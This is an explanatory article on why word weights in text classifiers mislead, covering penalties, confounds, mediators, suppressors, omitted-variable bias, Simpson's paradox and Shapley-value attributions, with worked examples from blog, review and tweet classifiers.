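# Confounding and the interpretation of word weights in text classifiers

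## Word weights, confounds and interactions

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into classes, such as spam and non-spam email, favourable and unfavourable film reviews, or blogs by younger and older people. The simplest classifiers give every word a number, its weight, and add up the weights of the words in a text to choose its class. Engineers mostly care whether the class is right, but linguists, psychologists and political scientists often care more about the weights, because a list of the words with the largest weights looks like a description of how one group's writing differs from another's.

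A classifier's word weights can mislead. If most of the older bloggers in a collection are men, words that men use more than women will look characteristic of older people, even if men's vocabulary doesn't change with age. Gender is a confound here, a variable that is associated with both the words and the class and accounts for some or all of the link between them.

### From a text to a score

A text classifier takes numbers as input, usually counts of words or phrases. *Concise comparative summaries (CCS) of large text corpora with a human experiment* (Jia, Miratrix and colleagues, 2014) represents a newspaper archive as a large table with one row per document and one column per phrase. Each cell holds the number of times the phrase appears in the document, and most cells hold zero. The table preserves word order only within phrases. Each column is a feature, meaning a measured property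 of a text, and the class to predict is the label. Researchers often divide the counts by the length of the text so that long texts do not get high values just because they contain more words.

Logistic regression, a standard method for building classifiers, turns the features into a probability in two steps, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, set out. The classifier multiplies each feature *x* by its weight *w*, adds up the products, and adds a constant *b*:

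*z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*

The score *z* can be any number, so a second formula squeezes it into the range between 0 and 1:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Solving the second formula for *z* gives the log-odds of the label, the natural logarithm of *P*/(1 − *P*), so a score of 0 means even odds. In the textbook's example, a short film review contains three positive words, each with a weight of 2.5, and two negative words, each with a weight of −5.0. Adding four smaller features and the constant gives a score of 0.833, which makes the probability of a favourable review 0.70. In practice, a training procedure adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit a collection of texts with known labels.

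### What a weight measures

A weight (often called a "coefficient") is the change in the log-odds of the label when the weight's feature goes up by one unit and every other feature stays the same.

An invented classifier predicts whether a blogger is over forty from two features, the uses per thousand words of "years" and of "like". Their weights are 0.4 and −0.3, and the constant is −0.2. A blog with three uses of "years" and two of "like" per thousand words has a score, in log-odds, of 1.2 − 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, which is a probability of 0.60. A fourth "years" raises the score to 0.8 and the probability to 0.69. A blog with three uses of "years" and twelve of "like" has a score of −2.6 and a probability of 0.07, and one more "years" raises the probability only to 0.10. The extra "years" adds 0.4 to the log-odds in both cases, but how much it changes the probability depends on the blog's initial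 score.

The unit affects any ranking of words by weight. Common phrases vary more from text to text than rare ones, and Miratrix and Ackerman (2015), in *Conducting sparse feature selection on arbitrarily long phrases in text corpora*, point out that a phrase with high variability needs a smaller weight to have the same effect on the prediction. They therefore rescale the counts before fitting. Without a step like this, the ranking partly reflects how rare each phrase is.

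The condition that every other feature stays the same causes more trouble. *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, a tutorial for the scikit-learn software library, gives an example from a 1985 survey of 534 people. On a plain plot, wages rise with age, but in a linear model that also includes education and work experience, age gets a negative weight. Both results are correct, because the plot lets the other features vary with age and the model holds them fixed. But in the rows of data that the tutorial prints, experience always equals age minus years of education minus six. Hardly anyone can get a year older without a change in education or experience, so the data contain very few of the comparisons that the negative weight describes. Word counts have a milder version of this problem. Some articles mention "chancellor" more often without mentioning "Merkel"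 more often, but there may not be many.

### How correlated words share or trade weight

A text classifier can easily have more features than training texts. A word that occurs in only one class by chance would then get a huge weight, so most software adds a penalty on large weights. The L2 penalty, or ridge, is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, and the L1 penalty, or lasso, is proportional to the sum of their absolute values. The choice of penalty largely determines how a group of related words appears in the final list.

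Suppose that two words always occur together and their weights must add up to 1. The L2 penalty is 1² + 0² = 1 if one word has all the weight, but 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 if they share it equally, so L2 spreads the weight. The L1 penalty is 1 in both cases, so small accidental differences determine the split. With real words, which never match perfectly, the one that fits the training texts slightly better tends to get all the weight, while the other gets zero. According to the documentation of glmnet, an R package for fitting such models, ridge (L2) pulls the weights of correlated features towards each other, while the lasso (L1) tends to keep one and discard the rest.

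Both ridge and L1 penalties can make a word list misleading. According to *Genomic selection using regularized linear regression models*, which applies these methods to genetic markers, ridge gives each of *k* identical features 1/*k* of the weight it would get alone. Six words that always occur together and share a total weight of 1 would therefore get about 0.17 each, and rank below an unrelated word with a weight of 0.3. An L1 penalty can instead drop words that matter. In a simulation in *Review and evaluation of penalised regression methods for risk prediction*, four features had correlations of 0.8 with one another and all affected the outcome, but the lasso could keep a random subset of them. It still predicted almost as well as ridge. In the runs with the least data, its median score for ranking cases above non-cases was 0.868, against 0.872 for ridge. Good accuracy is therefore not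 evidence that the lasso kept the right words.

A word with a weight of zero may still be related to the label. According to *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024), the lasso drops any variable whose added predictive benefit does not exceed the added penalty. A dropped word may be only weakly related to the label, or strongly related but redundant. Jia and colleagues used the lasso to summarise how the *New York Times* covered various countries in 2009. The phrases for Mexico include "president felipe" but not the president's surname, Calderón. The missing surname does not mean that the newspaper's coverage of Mexico left him out.

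Words with similar meanings are not always redundant under an L1 penalty, though, because redundancy depends on whether the words rise and fall together in the same texts. Nguyen, Smith and Rosé (2011), in *Author Age Prediction from Text using Linear Regression*, used an L1 penalty when predicting people's ages from blogs, telephone conversations and a breast cancer forum. Of 61,416 features, 510 had nonzero weights. These included "granddaughter", "grandson" and "grandchildren", presumably because a person who mentions one need not mention the others.

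In the wage survey, the weights of age and experience depended on the choice of penalty. With almost no penalty, age had a negative weight and experience a positive one. With a stronger L2 penalty, both weights were positive and small, and the predictions were about as good as before. With an L1 penalty, one of the two variables dropped out of the model. When the L1 model was refitted in scikit-learn on different parts of the data, the weights of age and experience varied a lot. A reader who saw only one of these models could have drawn an overconfident conclusion about how age relates to pay.

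### "Spielberg" in film reviews

Besides the problems caused by penalties and correlated words, a list of heavily weighted words can include some that arguably do not belong there. Wang and Culotta (2020) give examples in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*. They trained a logistic regression on word counts in 10,662 labelled sentences from film reviews and examined words with large weights. "Enjoyable" and "masterpiece" had positive weights, as expected, but so did "animated" and "spielberg". "Seagal", the name of an actor known mostly for martial-arts films, had a negative weight larger in size than that of "failure".

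Many of Steven Spielberg's films have good reviews, so the positive weight on his name is correct and helps to predict good reviews, including in new sentences from the same collection. It stops helping when Spielberg makes a bad film. It would be a mistake to read the weight as a fact about the language of praise. Wang and Culotta call a word's link to the label genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to be a determining factor in assigning the label. Their two annotators agreed on 96% of words.

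To separate genuine from spurious words automatically, they looked for sentences with nearly the same context around a different word. "It's refreshing to see a movie that" comes from a favourable sentence, and its closest match, with "rare" in place of "refreshing", comes from an unfavourable one. A phrase about the direction of "spielberg" matches one about the direction of "kevin", and both are favourable. A second classifier, trained on such comparisons, scored between 0.66 and 0.82 at separating the words, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

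The weight of "spielberg" is confounded even though it is estimated with other words, such as "enjoyable" and "masterpiece", held fixed. The model has no feature for who directed the film, apart from the name itself. The director is why the name appears in the review and, through the quality of the film, partly why the review is favourable.

### Confounds, mediators and interactions

Children with bigger feet read better because they tend to be older and have had more years of school. Age is a confound here. The raw association between two things is how they go together when nothing else is held fixed, and it is strong for shoe size and reading ability. The adjusted association is how they go together among people who are alike on the confounds. Among eight-year-olds, for example, shoe size is presumably almost unrelated to reading ability.

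*Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* (Landeiro and Culotta, 2017) defines a confounder for text classifiers as a variable correlated with both the features and the label. In one task, a classifier predicted where Twitter users live from their tweets, and gender and location were correlated in the training data. The classifier can then treat words that men and women use at different rates as evidence of location. If the model leaves gender out, the resulting error in the weights is omitted-variable bias.

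Their definition is convenient, but it also fits variables that are not confounds. For example, drinking coffee late in the evening makes people tired the next day, mostly because they sleep less. Sleep is correlated with both the coffee and the tiredness, but it is a mediator, a variable through which one thing affects another. Comparing only people who slept equally long would make late coffee look nearly harmless. Similarly, older people write "granddaughter" more often mainly because more of them have one. If a researcher compares only people with grandchildren, most of the word's link to age will disappear. Whether this is a correction or a mistake depends on the research question. Researchers cannot tell a confound from a mediator by correlations alone; they also need to know what causes what.

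In an interaction, a feature's link to the label differs between groups of people or texts, much as extra water helps a fern but kills a cactus. A plain linear model cannot represent this because it has one weight per word across all groups, so the researcher has to add a feature that counts the word in one group only. Nguyen and colleagues did this for their three collections, giving each feature a shared weight and a separate weight for each collection, which is added to the shared one. Positive weights point to older people. The separate weight for "well" was −0.112 in blogs and 1.644 in telephone conversations, so the word is a much stronger sign of older age on the telephone than in a blog.

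People who say that age and gender "interact" in a set of texts may mean this, or they may mean only that the sample has more women among the young than among the old. The invented figures below show the percentage of writers who use a given word. In the first row, 80 of the 100 young writers and 20 of the 100 older ones are women. In the second, women make up half of each age group.

| | Young women | Older women | Young men | Older men | All young | All older |
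|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age and gender correlated in the sample | 60 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 52 | 28 |
| Word's link to age differs by gender | 60 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 45 | 25 |

In both rows, the raw association suggests that the word marks youth. In the first row, the word is unrelated to age, because the difference disappears when women and men are considered separately. It would not have appeared in a sample with equal numbers of women and men in each age group. In the second row, the sample is already balanced and the word does mark youth, but only among women. Adjusting for gender there gives an average difference of 20 points, which is true of neither women nor men, so the difference should be reported separately for each. Real collections can have both problems at once.

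Researchers usually publish weights from models whose only features are words. Each weight is calculated with the other words held fixed, so it differs from a raw association. It also differs from an adjusted association in the sense above, because the people who wrote the texts may still differ in age, gender or anything else that the word counts do not fully capture.

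## Deciding what the weights are meant to show

An invented classifier predicts from people's blogs whether they have depression. It gives the word "tired" a weight of 0.8, so each extra use per thousand words adds 0.8 to the log-odds. A reader could take that number to mean any of the following:

1. The classifier uses "tired" as a sign of depression.
2. People with depression write "tired" more often than other people do.
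3. People with depression write "tired" more often than other people of the same age and gender.
4. Depression, or something tied to it such as poor sleep, causes people to write "tired".

Only the first claim is about the classifier. The others are about people, and the weight alone settles none of them.

### What evidence each claim needs

In a linear model, the weight alone is enough to support the claim about the classifier. Anyone can check the claim by raising the count of "tired" and watching the score go up. Even if the diagnoses had been shuffled before training, so that the weight arose by chance, it would still correctly describe what the classifier does with the word.

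The claim that depressed people write "tired" more often is about a raw association. A researcher can test it without a classifier, by comparing how often the two groups write the word. The word's weight is a poor substitute because a classifier can give all the weight to a correlated word such as "exhausted" and none to "tired". A feature can also get a large weight when it has no association with the label. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two channels of a brain recording, only one of which carries information about the label. The best linear classifier gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one, because it helps to cancel noise in the informative channel.

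A model with only one feature avoids this problem. In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) fit such a model to the grades of students in Portuguese schools, on a scale from 0 to 20. Each extra point in Portuguese goes with 0.77 extra points in mathematics (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.91). Since the model holds nothing else fixed, this number describes a raw association. A neural network with all the available information about the students predicted the mathematics grades better, but its individual weights did not correspond to anything about students.

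People also misread raw associations by mistaking the share of people with a condition who use a word for the share of the word's users who have the condition. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 bloggers have depression, and that 50 of them write "tired", compared with 180 of the other 900. The word is two and a half times as common among bloggers with depression (50% against 20%), but only 50 of the 230 bloggers who write it, or 22%, have depression.

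To compare people of the same age and gender, a researcher needs the age and gender of each blogger, and enough bloggers with and without depression in each combination of the two. If women write "tired" more often than men, and make up a larger share of the depressed bloggers than of the others, the word can have a raw association with depression even when the association adjusted for age and gender is zero.

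The raw association can also be zero when the word is informative within each gender. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) gives an extreme case, equivalent to tossing two coins and setting the label to 1 if exactly one lands heads. Neither coin alone helps predict the label, but together they determine it. The blogs would show a similar pattern if depression raised women's use of "tired" and lowered men's by the same amount. With equal numbers of women and men in each group, people with and without depression would use the word at the same overall rate. Averaging the differences for women and men would also hide the interaction.

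The statement about people that comes closest to the meaning of a weight is that "tired" carries information about depression that the other words in the model do not, and this statement is not on the list. As Raskutti and colleagues explain, the lasso can pick out the features with such extra information if the linear model is correct and some further conditions hold. But a feature can easily have a weight without carrying extra information. If two identical features share the weight equally, for example, the model uses both, although neither adds anything to the other. Few readers of a word list are interested in this kind of information anyway, because it depends on which other words the researcher happened to include.

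If chance decided who became depressed, the causal claim would be as easy to test as the raw association. Raskutti and colleagues prove that a variable that researchers assign at random is associated with an outcome exactly when it affects the outcome. But nobody can assign depression to bloggers at random, so researchers need other evidence. For example, they could follow the same people before, during and after an episode of depression, but they would still have to argue that nothing else in those people's lives explains the change in their writing.

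### Words as effects of age and illness

Age and illness influence what people write, and a classifier infers them from the text. People who work with regression models often call a weight the "effect" of a feature, but a phrase like "the effect of 'grandchildren' on age" makes no sense as a causal claim. Deleting "grandchildren" from a blog changes the blogger's predicted age but not their real age, just as deleting "tired" from a text does not change whether its writer is ill.

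Neuroscientists have the same problem when they use brain recordings to predict what a person heard or did. Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, distinguish encoding models, which predict the recordings from the experimental condition, from decoding models, which predict the condition from the recordings. They also consider whether the condition comes before the brain activity, as a sound does, or is produced by it, as a hand movement is. Age and depression come before the text, like the sound, so a classifier that predicts them from text is a decoding model that predicts causes from their effects. An encoding model for the blogs would predict how often people write "tired" from whether they have depression.

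In a decoding model of this kind, a feature can be useful without being an effect of the condition. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, use the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. In their formula, diabetes raises the patient's blood glucose by 40 units and an average breakfast raises it by 24. For a given glucose reading, a model that includes breakfast size gives a lower probability of diabetes if the breakfast was large, because the food accounts for part of the reading. Ruling out the false conclusion that a large breakfast protects against diabetes requires knowing what raises blood glucose, which the data alone do not show. The word "shift" could play the same role in the blogs as breakfast does here. Night work makes people tired whether or not they are depressed, so "shift" could get a negative weight even if depressed people write it as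 often as anyone else.

A real effect can also be useless for prediction. Suppose that depression leads people to write about insomnia, and that posts about insomnia often mention melatonin, a hormone some people take to help them sleep. Depression then makes people write "melatonin" more often, but if it does so only through "insomnia", a classifier that already has the count of "insomnia" gains nothing from "melatonin".

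Weichwald and colleagues recorded people's brain activity while a screen instructed them either to rest or to plan a reaching movement, and reduced the recordings to six components. In the encoding analysis, all six components varied with the instruction. In the decoding analysis of the same data, only two detectably improved the prediction of the instruction. Because the researchers controlled the instruction, they could conclude that it affected all six components, and that it affected the other four only indirectly. Someone who looked only at the decoding model would have missed those four. The researchers acknowledge that more data can change such conclusions, since failing to detect a contribution does not prove there is none.

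The causal reading of the encoding model depends on researchers controlling the instruction, but they cannot choose who has depression. If depressed bloggers write "tired" more often, depression may be the reason, but a new baby or a bereavement can bring on both depression and tiredness. An encoding model of the blogs therefore gives only an association between depression and word use, adjusted for age and gender if the model includes them. Age is a little easier to interpret, because no life event can make someone older and also change how they write. But older bloggers belong to a different generation and may have different reasons for blogging, so a difference between age groups need not come from ageing.

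### When the text comes before the label

Sometimes the text does influence the label. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give the example of votes on whether a product review is helpful. People vote after they read the review, so a phrase in it can affect the votes, and a website could measure that effect by showing readers two versions. Star ratings are different, because reviewers write the text to explain the rating. Predicting depression from blogs is more like predicting star ratings.

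The direction of causation between text and label matters when a researcher wants a classifier to ignore something, such as a film's genre when it predicts star ratings. Ideally, the prediction for a review would stay the same if the genre had been different and the text had changed accordingly. Nobody can observe that other text, so Veitch and colleagues derive conditions that such a classifier must meet on observed data. If the label influences the text, predictions must be independent of genre among reviews with the same true rating. If the text influences the label, and a common cause links the label to genre, predictions must be independent of genre across all reviews.

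The two conditions generally conflict. Suppose 60 of 100 romantic comedies and 30 of 100 horror films have good ratings. A classifier that gets every rating right predicts 60 good ratings for the comedies and 30 for the horror films. It meets the condition within each rating but not the condition across all reviews, and forcing it to meet the second would make it less accurate.

Veitch and colleagues tested this with BERT, a neural language model, on Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery. In one task the model predicted helpfulness, which the text influences. In another it predicted whether the product had the category tag "Clothing", which influences the text. In both, the researchers wanted the model to ignore whether the review was positive. They trained versions with a penalty for violating one condition or the other, then swapped positive and negative adjectives in the reviews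 and measured how much the predictions changed. The penalty that matched the causal direction made the predictions more stable. In the category task, the wrong penalty made them less stable than no penalty at all, so adjusting for a confound can do harm if the researcher has the causal direction wrong.

### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers also disagree about what an explanation of a classifier should describe. Much of the argument concerns Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit. In a text classifier, a word's Shapley value is an attribution, a score for how much the word contributed to the model's output for one text. The calculation reveals the words of the text one at a time, records how much the model's expected output changes at each step, and averages each word's changes over all possible orders. Researchers disagree about what to assume about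 the words that are still hidden. The "interventional" version ignores any correlation between the hidden words and the revealed ones, while the "observational" version uses the revealed words to estimate the hidden ones.

Suppose a linear model uses "tired" but ignores "exhausted", the two words have a correlation of 0.8, and a blog is one standard deviation above average on both. If the weight of "tired" is 1 per standard deviation, the interventional scores are 1 for "tired" and 0 for "exhausted". The observational scores depend on what each word reveals about the other. Revealing "exhausted" first raises the expected output by 0.8, because a blog that uses "exhausted" often probably uses "tired" often too. Revealing "tired" then adds 0.2. In the other order, "tired" adds 1 and "exhausted" adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives "tired" a score of 0.6 and "exhausted" a score of 0.4,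 even though the model ignores "exhausted".

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that each version is right for some purposes. Someone refused a loan wants to know what the bank's model uses, so the explanation should be true to the model. Using data from the lender LendingClub, Chen and colleagues set each applicant's features to the average one by one, starting with those ranked highest by an explanation. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when the order followed the interventional scores, because the observational scores gave some credit to features that made little or no difference to the model's predictions.

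A biologist looking for genes that affect the response to a drug cares less about the model, so the explanation should be true to the data. Chen and colleagues took gene activity measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then trained a lasso model, which tends to drop correlated features. The observational scores recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional scores did. A model that mixed L1 and L2 penalties, which spreads the weight over correlated genes, worked about as well with interventional scores. It took seconds to train, whereas the observational calculation took hours.

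The weights of a linear model are "true to the model". A word's interventional score is its weight multiplied by the difference between its count in the text and its average count, so a word with a weight of zero never gets credit. However, observational scores don't establish the causal claim. In the simulation, the genes caused the response and there was no hidden confound, but in the blogs, observational scores would also give credit to words that are merely correlated with the writer's gender.

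Not everyone accepts that the choice depends on the purpose. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that the interventional version is the right one in general, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the matter controversial.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, propose that explanation methods should at least have the statistical association property, which means that every feature a method marks as important is statistically associated with the label. They argue that marking unrelated features misleads people who use explanations to find faults in models and data, make discoveries, or decide what to change in the world. The weights of linear models lack this property, as do Shapley values and many other popular methods, because they can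 mark suppressors as important. Suppressors are features that are unrelated to the label but help the model by cancelling unwanted variation in another feature.

According to *Feature salience* (2026), many users and developers believe that popular attribution methods highlight only features associated with the class being predicted. The paper discusses a well-known case in which a method highlighted a photographer's watermark in a task of telling cars from horses. Researchers then found that the watermark appeared in only one of the two classes. This finding, rather than the highlighting, established the association, since the method could also have highlighted a watermark that was equally common in both.

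Requiring this property rules out some errors but not confounding. "Spielberg" has the property in film reviews because the name is more common in favourable ones. The requirement can also be too strict, since some words are informative only in combination. If reviewers write "not good" as often as "not bad", "not" may be equally common in favourable and unfavourable reviews, but a classifier that ignores it will get both phrases wrong. Martin and Haufe accept that checking features one at a time misses information of this kind. They think a better method has to draw on knowledge of what causes what.

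Someone debugging a classifier can object that they need to know everything it uses, whether or not it is associated with the label. Suppose "shift" has a large negative weight in the depression classifier, although depressed people write the word as often as others. If a company applies the classifier to posts by programmers, who write about the shift key, it will miss some who are depressed, and an explanation that leaves out "shift" wouldn't show why. Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position*, call for more explanation methods for questioning models, including by finding and fixing bugs. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish auditing a model from using it to learn about the world, and note that an auditor may even care how the model responds to combinations of features that never occur.

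Haufe and colleagues grant that a developer may want a list of all the features a model uses, and that no single explanation can serve everyone. They add that such a list doesn't show why the model uses a feature. In a hiring model, a nonzero weight on gender may reflect a link between gender and job performance, or it may remove the influence of gender from another feature, such as a test score. This seems right, and it leaves little to dispute about weights. They suit a developer who wants to know which features the model uses, but not a linguist who wants to know how depressed people write. A published word list could serve both by giving each word's rate in the two groups next to its weight.

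Inferring causation from attribution is particularly risky. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls confusing the two a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes fields. The table gives the typical mistake for each of the four claims.

| Claim | Evidence required | Common overreach |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier uses "tired" as a sign of depression | The weight, if the model is linear; otherwise, tests with edited texts | Taking the weight as a fact about how depressed people write |
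| Depressed people write "tired" more often | The word's rate in each group, in a sample that represents the people in question | Concluding that most people who write "tired" are depressed |
| Depressed people write "tired" more often than others of the same age and gender | Rates within each combination of age and gender, or a model of the word's rate that includes both | Assuming that no other confound remains, or that the average difference applies to women and men alike |
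| Depression, or something tied to it, causes people to write "tired" | Random assignment where possible; otherwise, data on the order of events and a defensible account of other causes | Calling an adjusted association an effect, or treating the word as a cause of the illness |

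## How a confound or a suppressor changes a weight

Confounds and suppressors can both give a word a nonzero weight in an age classifier even if age doesn't affect how often people use the word. The algebra is simple in both cases, at least for linear models with few features.

### Omitted-variable bias

Landeiro and Culotta (2018), in *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift*, start from an ordinary linear regression in which a label *y* depends on a feature *x* and a confound *z*:

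*y* = β₀ + β₁*x* + β₂*z* + error

Here β₁ is the weight of the feature in a model that includes the confound, and β₂ is the weight of the confound. The confound is also related to the feature:

*z* = δ₀ + δ₁*x* + error

If a researcher leaves *z* out of the model, the feature has to stand in for it. Replacing *z* in the first equation with the right-hand side of the second gives

*y* = (β₀ + β₂δ₀) + (β₁ + β₂δ₁)*x* + error

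The feature's weight is now β₁ + β₂δ₁. The extra term, β₂δ₁, is the omitted-variable bias, which is the confound's link to the label times its link to the feature. If either link is zero, there is no bias. Otherwise, the bias is positive if the links have the same sign and negative if they have opposite signs.

Suppose a collection contains blogs by 100 younger and 100 older people. Sixty of the younger bloggers and 40 of the older ones are women. A certain word appears in the blogs of 30% of women and 10% of men, whatever their age. It therefore appears in 22 of the younger people's blogs (18 by women and 4 by men) and in 18 of the older people's (12 by women and 6 by men).

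To apply the formula, let the label be 1 for younger people and 0 for older ones. Age makes no difference to use of the word within either gender, so β₁ is zero. Young people make up 60% of the women and 40% of the men, so β₂ is 0.20. The other factor, δ₁, is the share of women among people who use the word minus their share among people who do not. Women make up 30 of the 40 users (75%) and 70 of the 160 others (43.75%), so δ₁ is 0.3125. The bias is 0.20 × 0.3125 = 0.0625. Counting the bloggers directly gives the same difference, with young people making up 55% of the word's users and 48.75% of the others.

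A logistic regression with the word as its only feature would give it a weight of about 0.25 towards "young", which is the difference in log-odds between 55% and 48.75%. The difference in log-odds between the word's rates of 22% and 18% is also about 0.25. If the researcher adds gender to the model, the weight falls to zero.

A text classifier usually has no feature for gender, but it has features for many words that men and women use at different rates. Together, these words predict a writer's gender better than any one of them does, so the classifier spreads the bias across their weights. The bias in each weight may be small even though the classifier as a whole relies heavily on gender.

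The product formula also limits how large a difference a confound can explain. Nickerson and Brown (2019), in *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither*, give a version for yes-or-no variables, taken from earlier work by Cornfield and colleagues. Since δ₁ cannot be larger than 1, a confound can account for a whole raw difference only if its own link to the label is at least as large as that difference. In the blogs, gender's link to age is 20 percentage points. If the users of some other word were 35 points more likely to be young than everyone else, gender alone could not explain the difference.

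A confound can also hide a real difference. Suppose the word appears in the blogs of 28% of younger women, 32% of older women, 8% of younger men and 12% of older men. Older people use it more within each gender, but because there are more women among the young, the overall rate is 20% in both age groups. With slightly smaller differences (29% and 31% for women, 9% and 11% for men), the overall rates are 21% for the young and 19% for the old, so the raw association has the wrong sign.

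This reversal is called Simpson's paradox, and Nickerson and Brown describe a medical case. Among 700 patients with kidney stones, a keyhole operation succeeded in 83% of cases and open surgery in 78%. But open surgery did better for both large stones (73% against 69%) and small ones (93% against 87%). Its overall rate was lower because more of its patients had large stones, which are harder to treat. Each treatment was given to 350 patients, and 263 of those who had open surgery had large stones, compared with 80 of those who had the keyhole operation.

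### When a weight changes without confounding

A natural test for confounding is to fit the model with and without gender and see whether the word's weight changes. In linear regression, the change equals the confounding bias. In logistic regression, the weight can also change because of noncollapsibility, which Schuster, Twisk and colleagues (2021) examine in *Noncollapsibility and its role in quantifying confounding bias in logistic regression*.

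Suppose that half of a word's users are women, and so are half of the other bloggers. Gender then has no link to the word and cannot be a confound. Among women, 90% of the word's users are young, compared with 75% of the other bloggers. Among men, the figures are 25% and 10%, and for women and men together they are 57.5% and 42.5%. The difference is 15 points each time, but 15 points correspond to a larger difference in log-odds near 0% or 100% than near 50%. The word's weight is therefore 0.60 without gender in the model and 1.10 with it. Adding gender did not remove any bias, so a researcher would be wrong to conclude from the increase that almost half of the word's link to age had been hidden.

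According to *Making apples from oranges*, such changes occur even in an ideal randomised trial, however large. Schuster and colleagues therefore advise against the common rule that a change of more than 10% indicates confounding. In their simulations, the change could be larger or smaller than the bias. To measure the bias better, they suggest comparing the raw weight with the weight from a model that counts some people more than others, so that the confound is equally common in the groups being compared.

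The word that 30% of women and 10% of men use does not have this problem. Schuster and colleagues found no such effect when the feature had no link to the outcome with the confounds held fixed, so the fall in the word's weight from 0.25 to zero is due entirely to confounding.

### Smokers on Twitter

Omitted-variable bias does little harm to predictions as long as the confound's link to the label stays the same. Landeiro and Culotta illustrate this with a classifier that predicts from people's tweets whether they smoke. Suppose that, because of how researchers collected the training data, 90% of the women in it smoke and 50% of the men do. Words that women use more than men do will then get high positive weights. These weights help the classifier make predictions about new users if the proportions are the same. But if 10% of the women and 50% of the men among the new users smoke, the classifier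 will treat the words women use more as evidence of smoking when they are evidence against it.

The word from the blogs illustrates the size of the error. With equal numbers of women and men, 80% of people who use the word in the training data smoke, compared with 67.5% of those who don't. Among the new users, 20% of those who use the word smoke, compared with 32.5% of those who don't. The word's link to gender has not changed, but gender's link to smoking has gone from +0.40 to −0.40, so the word's link to smoking has gone from +0.125 to −0.125.

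Landeiro and Culotta built a classifier that adjusts for a known confound because they saw two reasons to expect such shifts. Labelling texts is expensive, so training sets are often small and can contain accidental links between the confound and the label. The links can also change over time. For example, a topic on social media may be associated with one political side this year and the other next year.

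Researchers usually test a classifier on texts held out from the same collection as the training texts. The held-out texts have the same confounds, so good accuracy on them is no evidence that the weights are unbiased.

### Suppressors

A suppressor is a feature that gets a weight although it has no association with what the model predicts. Haufe and colleagues give the example of age in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, where a model predicts a disease from blood pressure and age. The disease is equally common at all ages, but it is related to blood pressure, and normal blood pressure depends on age. The model can therefore predict the disease better if it gives age a weight that subtracts the part of the blood pressure reading due to age.

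The simplest numerical case comes from Haufe and colleagues in their earlier paper on brain recordings. One channel records the signal of interest plus noise, such as the patient's heartbeat, and another records only the noise:

*x*₁ = signal + noise
*x*₂ = noise

Subtracting *x*₂ from *x*₁ recovers the signal exactly, so the best weights are [1, −1]. The two weights have the same magnitude, but *x*₂ contains none of the signal. According to the paper, one can infer from these weights only that at least one of the channels contains the signal.

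The suppressor's weight can be positive or negative, and it can be larger in magnitude than the informative feature's weight. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), the informative feature *x*₁ is *a*₁ times the signal plus *d*₁ times the noise, and the suppressor *x*₂ is *d*₂ times the noise. The weights that recover the signal are 1/*a*₁ for *x*₁ and −*d*₁/(*a*₁*d*₂) for *x*₂. If *a*₁ is 1 and *d*₂ is a tenth of *d*₁, the weights are 1 and −10. If *a*₁ is 1 and the noise has opposite signs in the two features, the suppressor's weight is positive.

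The example in which the uninformative channel gets twice the weight has two classes of recordings. The average of *x*₁ is 1.5 in one class and −1.5 in the other, while the average of *x*₂ is zero in both. Within each class, *x*₁ has a variance of 1.02, *x*₂ has a variance of 0.15, and their covariance is −0.30. Because the covariance is negative, a high value of *x*₂ suggests that the noise in *x*₁ is low. The best guess at that noise is (−0.30/0.15)*x*₂, or −2*x*₂, and subtracting it from *x*₁ gives

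*x*₁ + 2*x*₂

The best linear classifier uses the weights [1, 2], which reduce the variance of the noise from 1.02 to 0.42. In Haufe and colleagues' simulated data, the correlation with the class label was 0.83 for *x*₁ alone, 0.04 for *x*₂ alone and 0.92 for the combination.

The ratio of two to one depends on the units. Rescaling both channels to a standard deviation of 1 changes the weights to about 1.8 and 0.8, so the uninformative channel no longer has the larger weight. With only two features on this scale, a suppressor always gets a smaller weight than the feature it removes noise from. But text classifiers have many features, and a suppressor can remove noise from several at once. Suppose that ten words each reflect a writer's age plus the topic, and an eleventh reflects only the topic. If the classifier gives each of the ten words a weight of 0.1, it needs a weight of −1 on the eleventh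 to cancel the topic.

Some common checks do not expose suppressors. Deleting a suppressor makes the predictions worse, just as deleting an informative feature does, and an L1 penalty can keep suppressors in the model. Some researchers decorrelate the features before training. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) analyses several ways to do this for a similar two-feature problem, and only partial regression removed the suppressor's influence.

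### A negative weight on "male"

Suppose that a researcher has a score for writing style that equals the writer's age in years, plus five if the writer is a man. A woman of thirty has a style score of 30 and a man of thirty has a score of 35. To recover age, a model has to subtract the five years again:

age = style score − 5 × male

The feature "male" gets a weight of −5, which means that a man is five years younger than a woman with the same style score. It gets this weight even if the men and women in the collection are equally old on average, so a reader could easily misread it as meaning that the men are younger. At least one real age model also has a negative weight on "male".

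Without a feature for gender, the classifier can use words instead. If men of all ages write "football" more often than women, the word can help remove the five years and may get a negative weight in a model of age. The word then looks like a mark of youth, although it is equally common among the young and the old.

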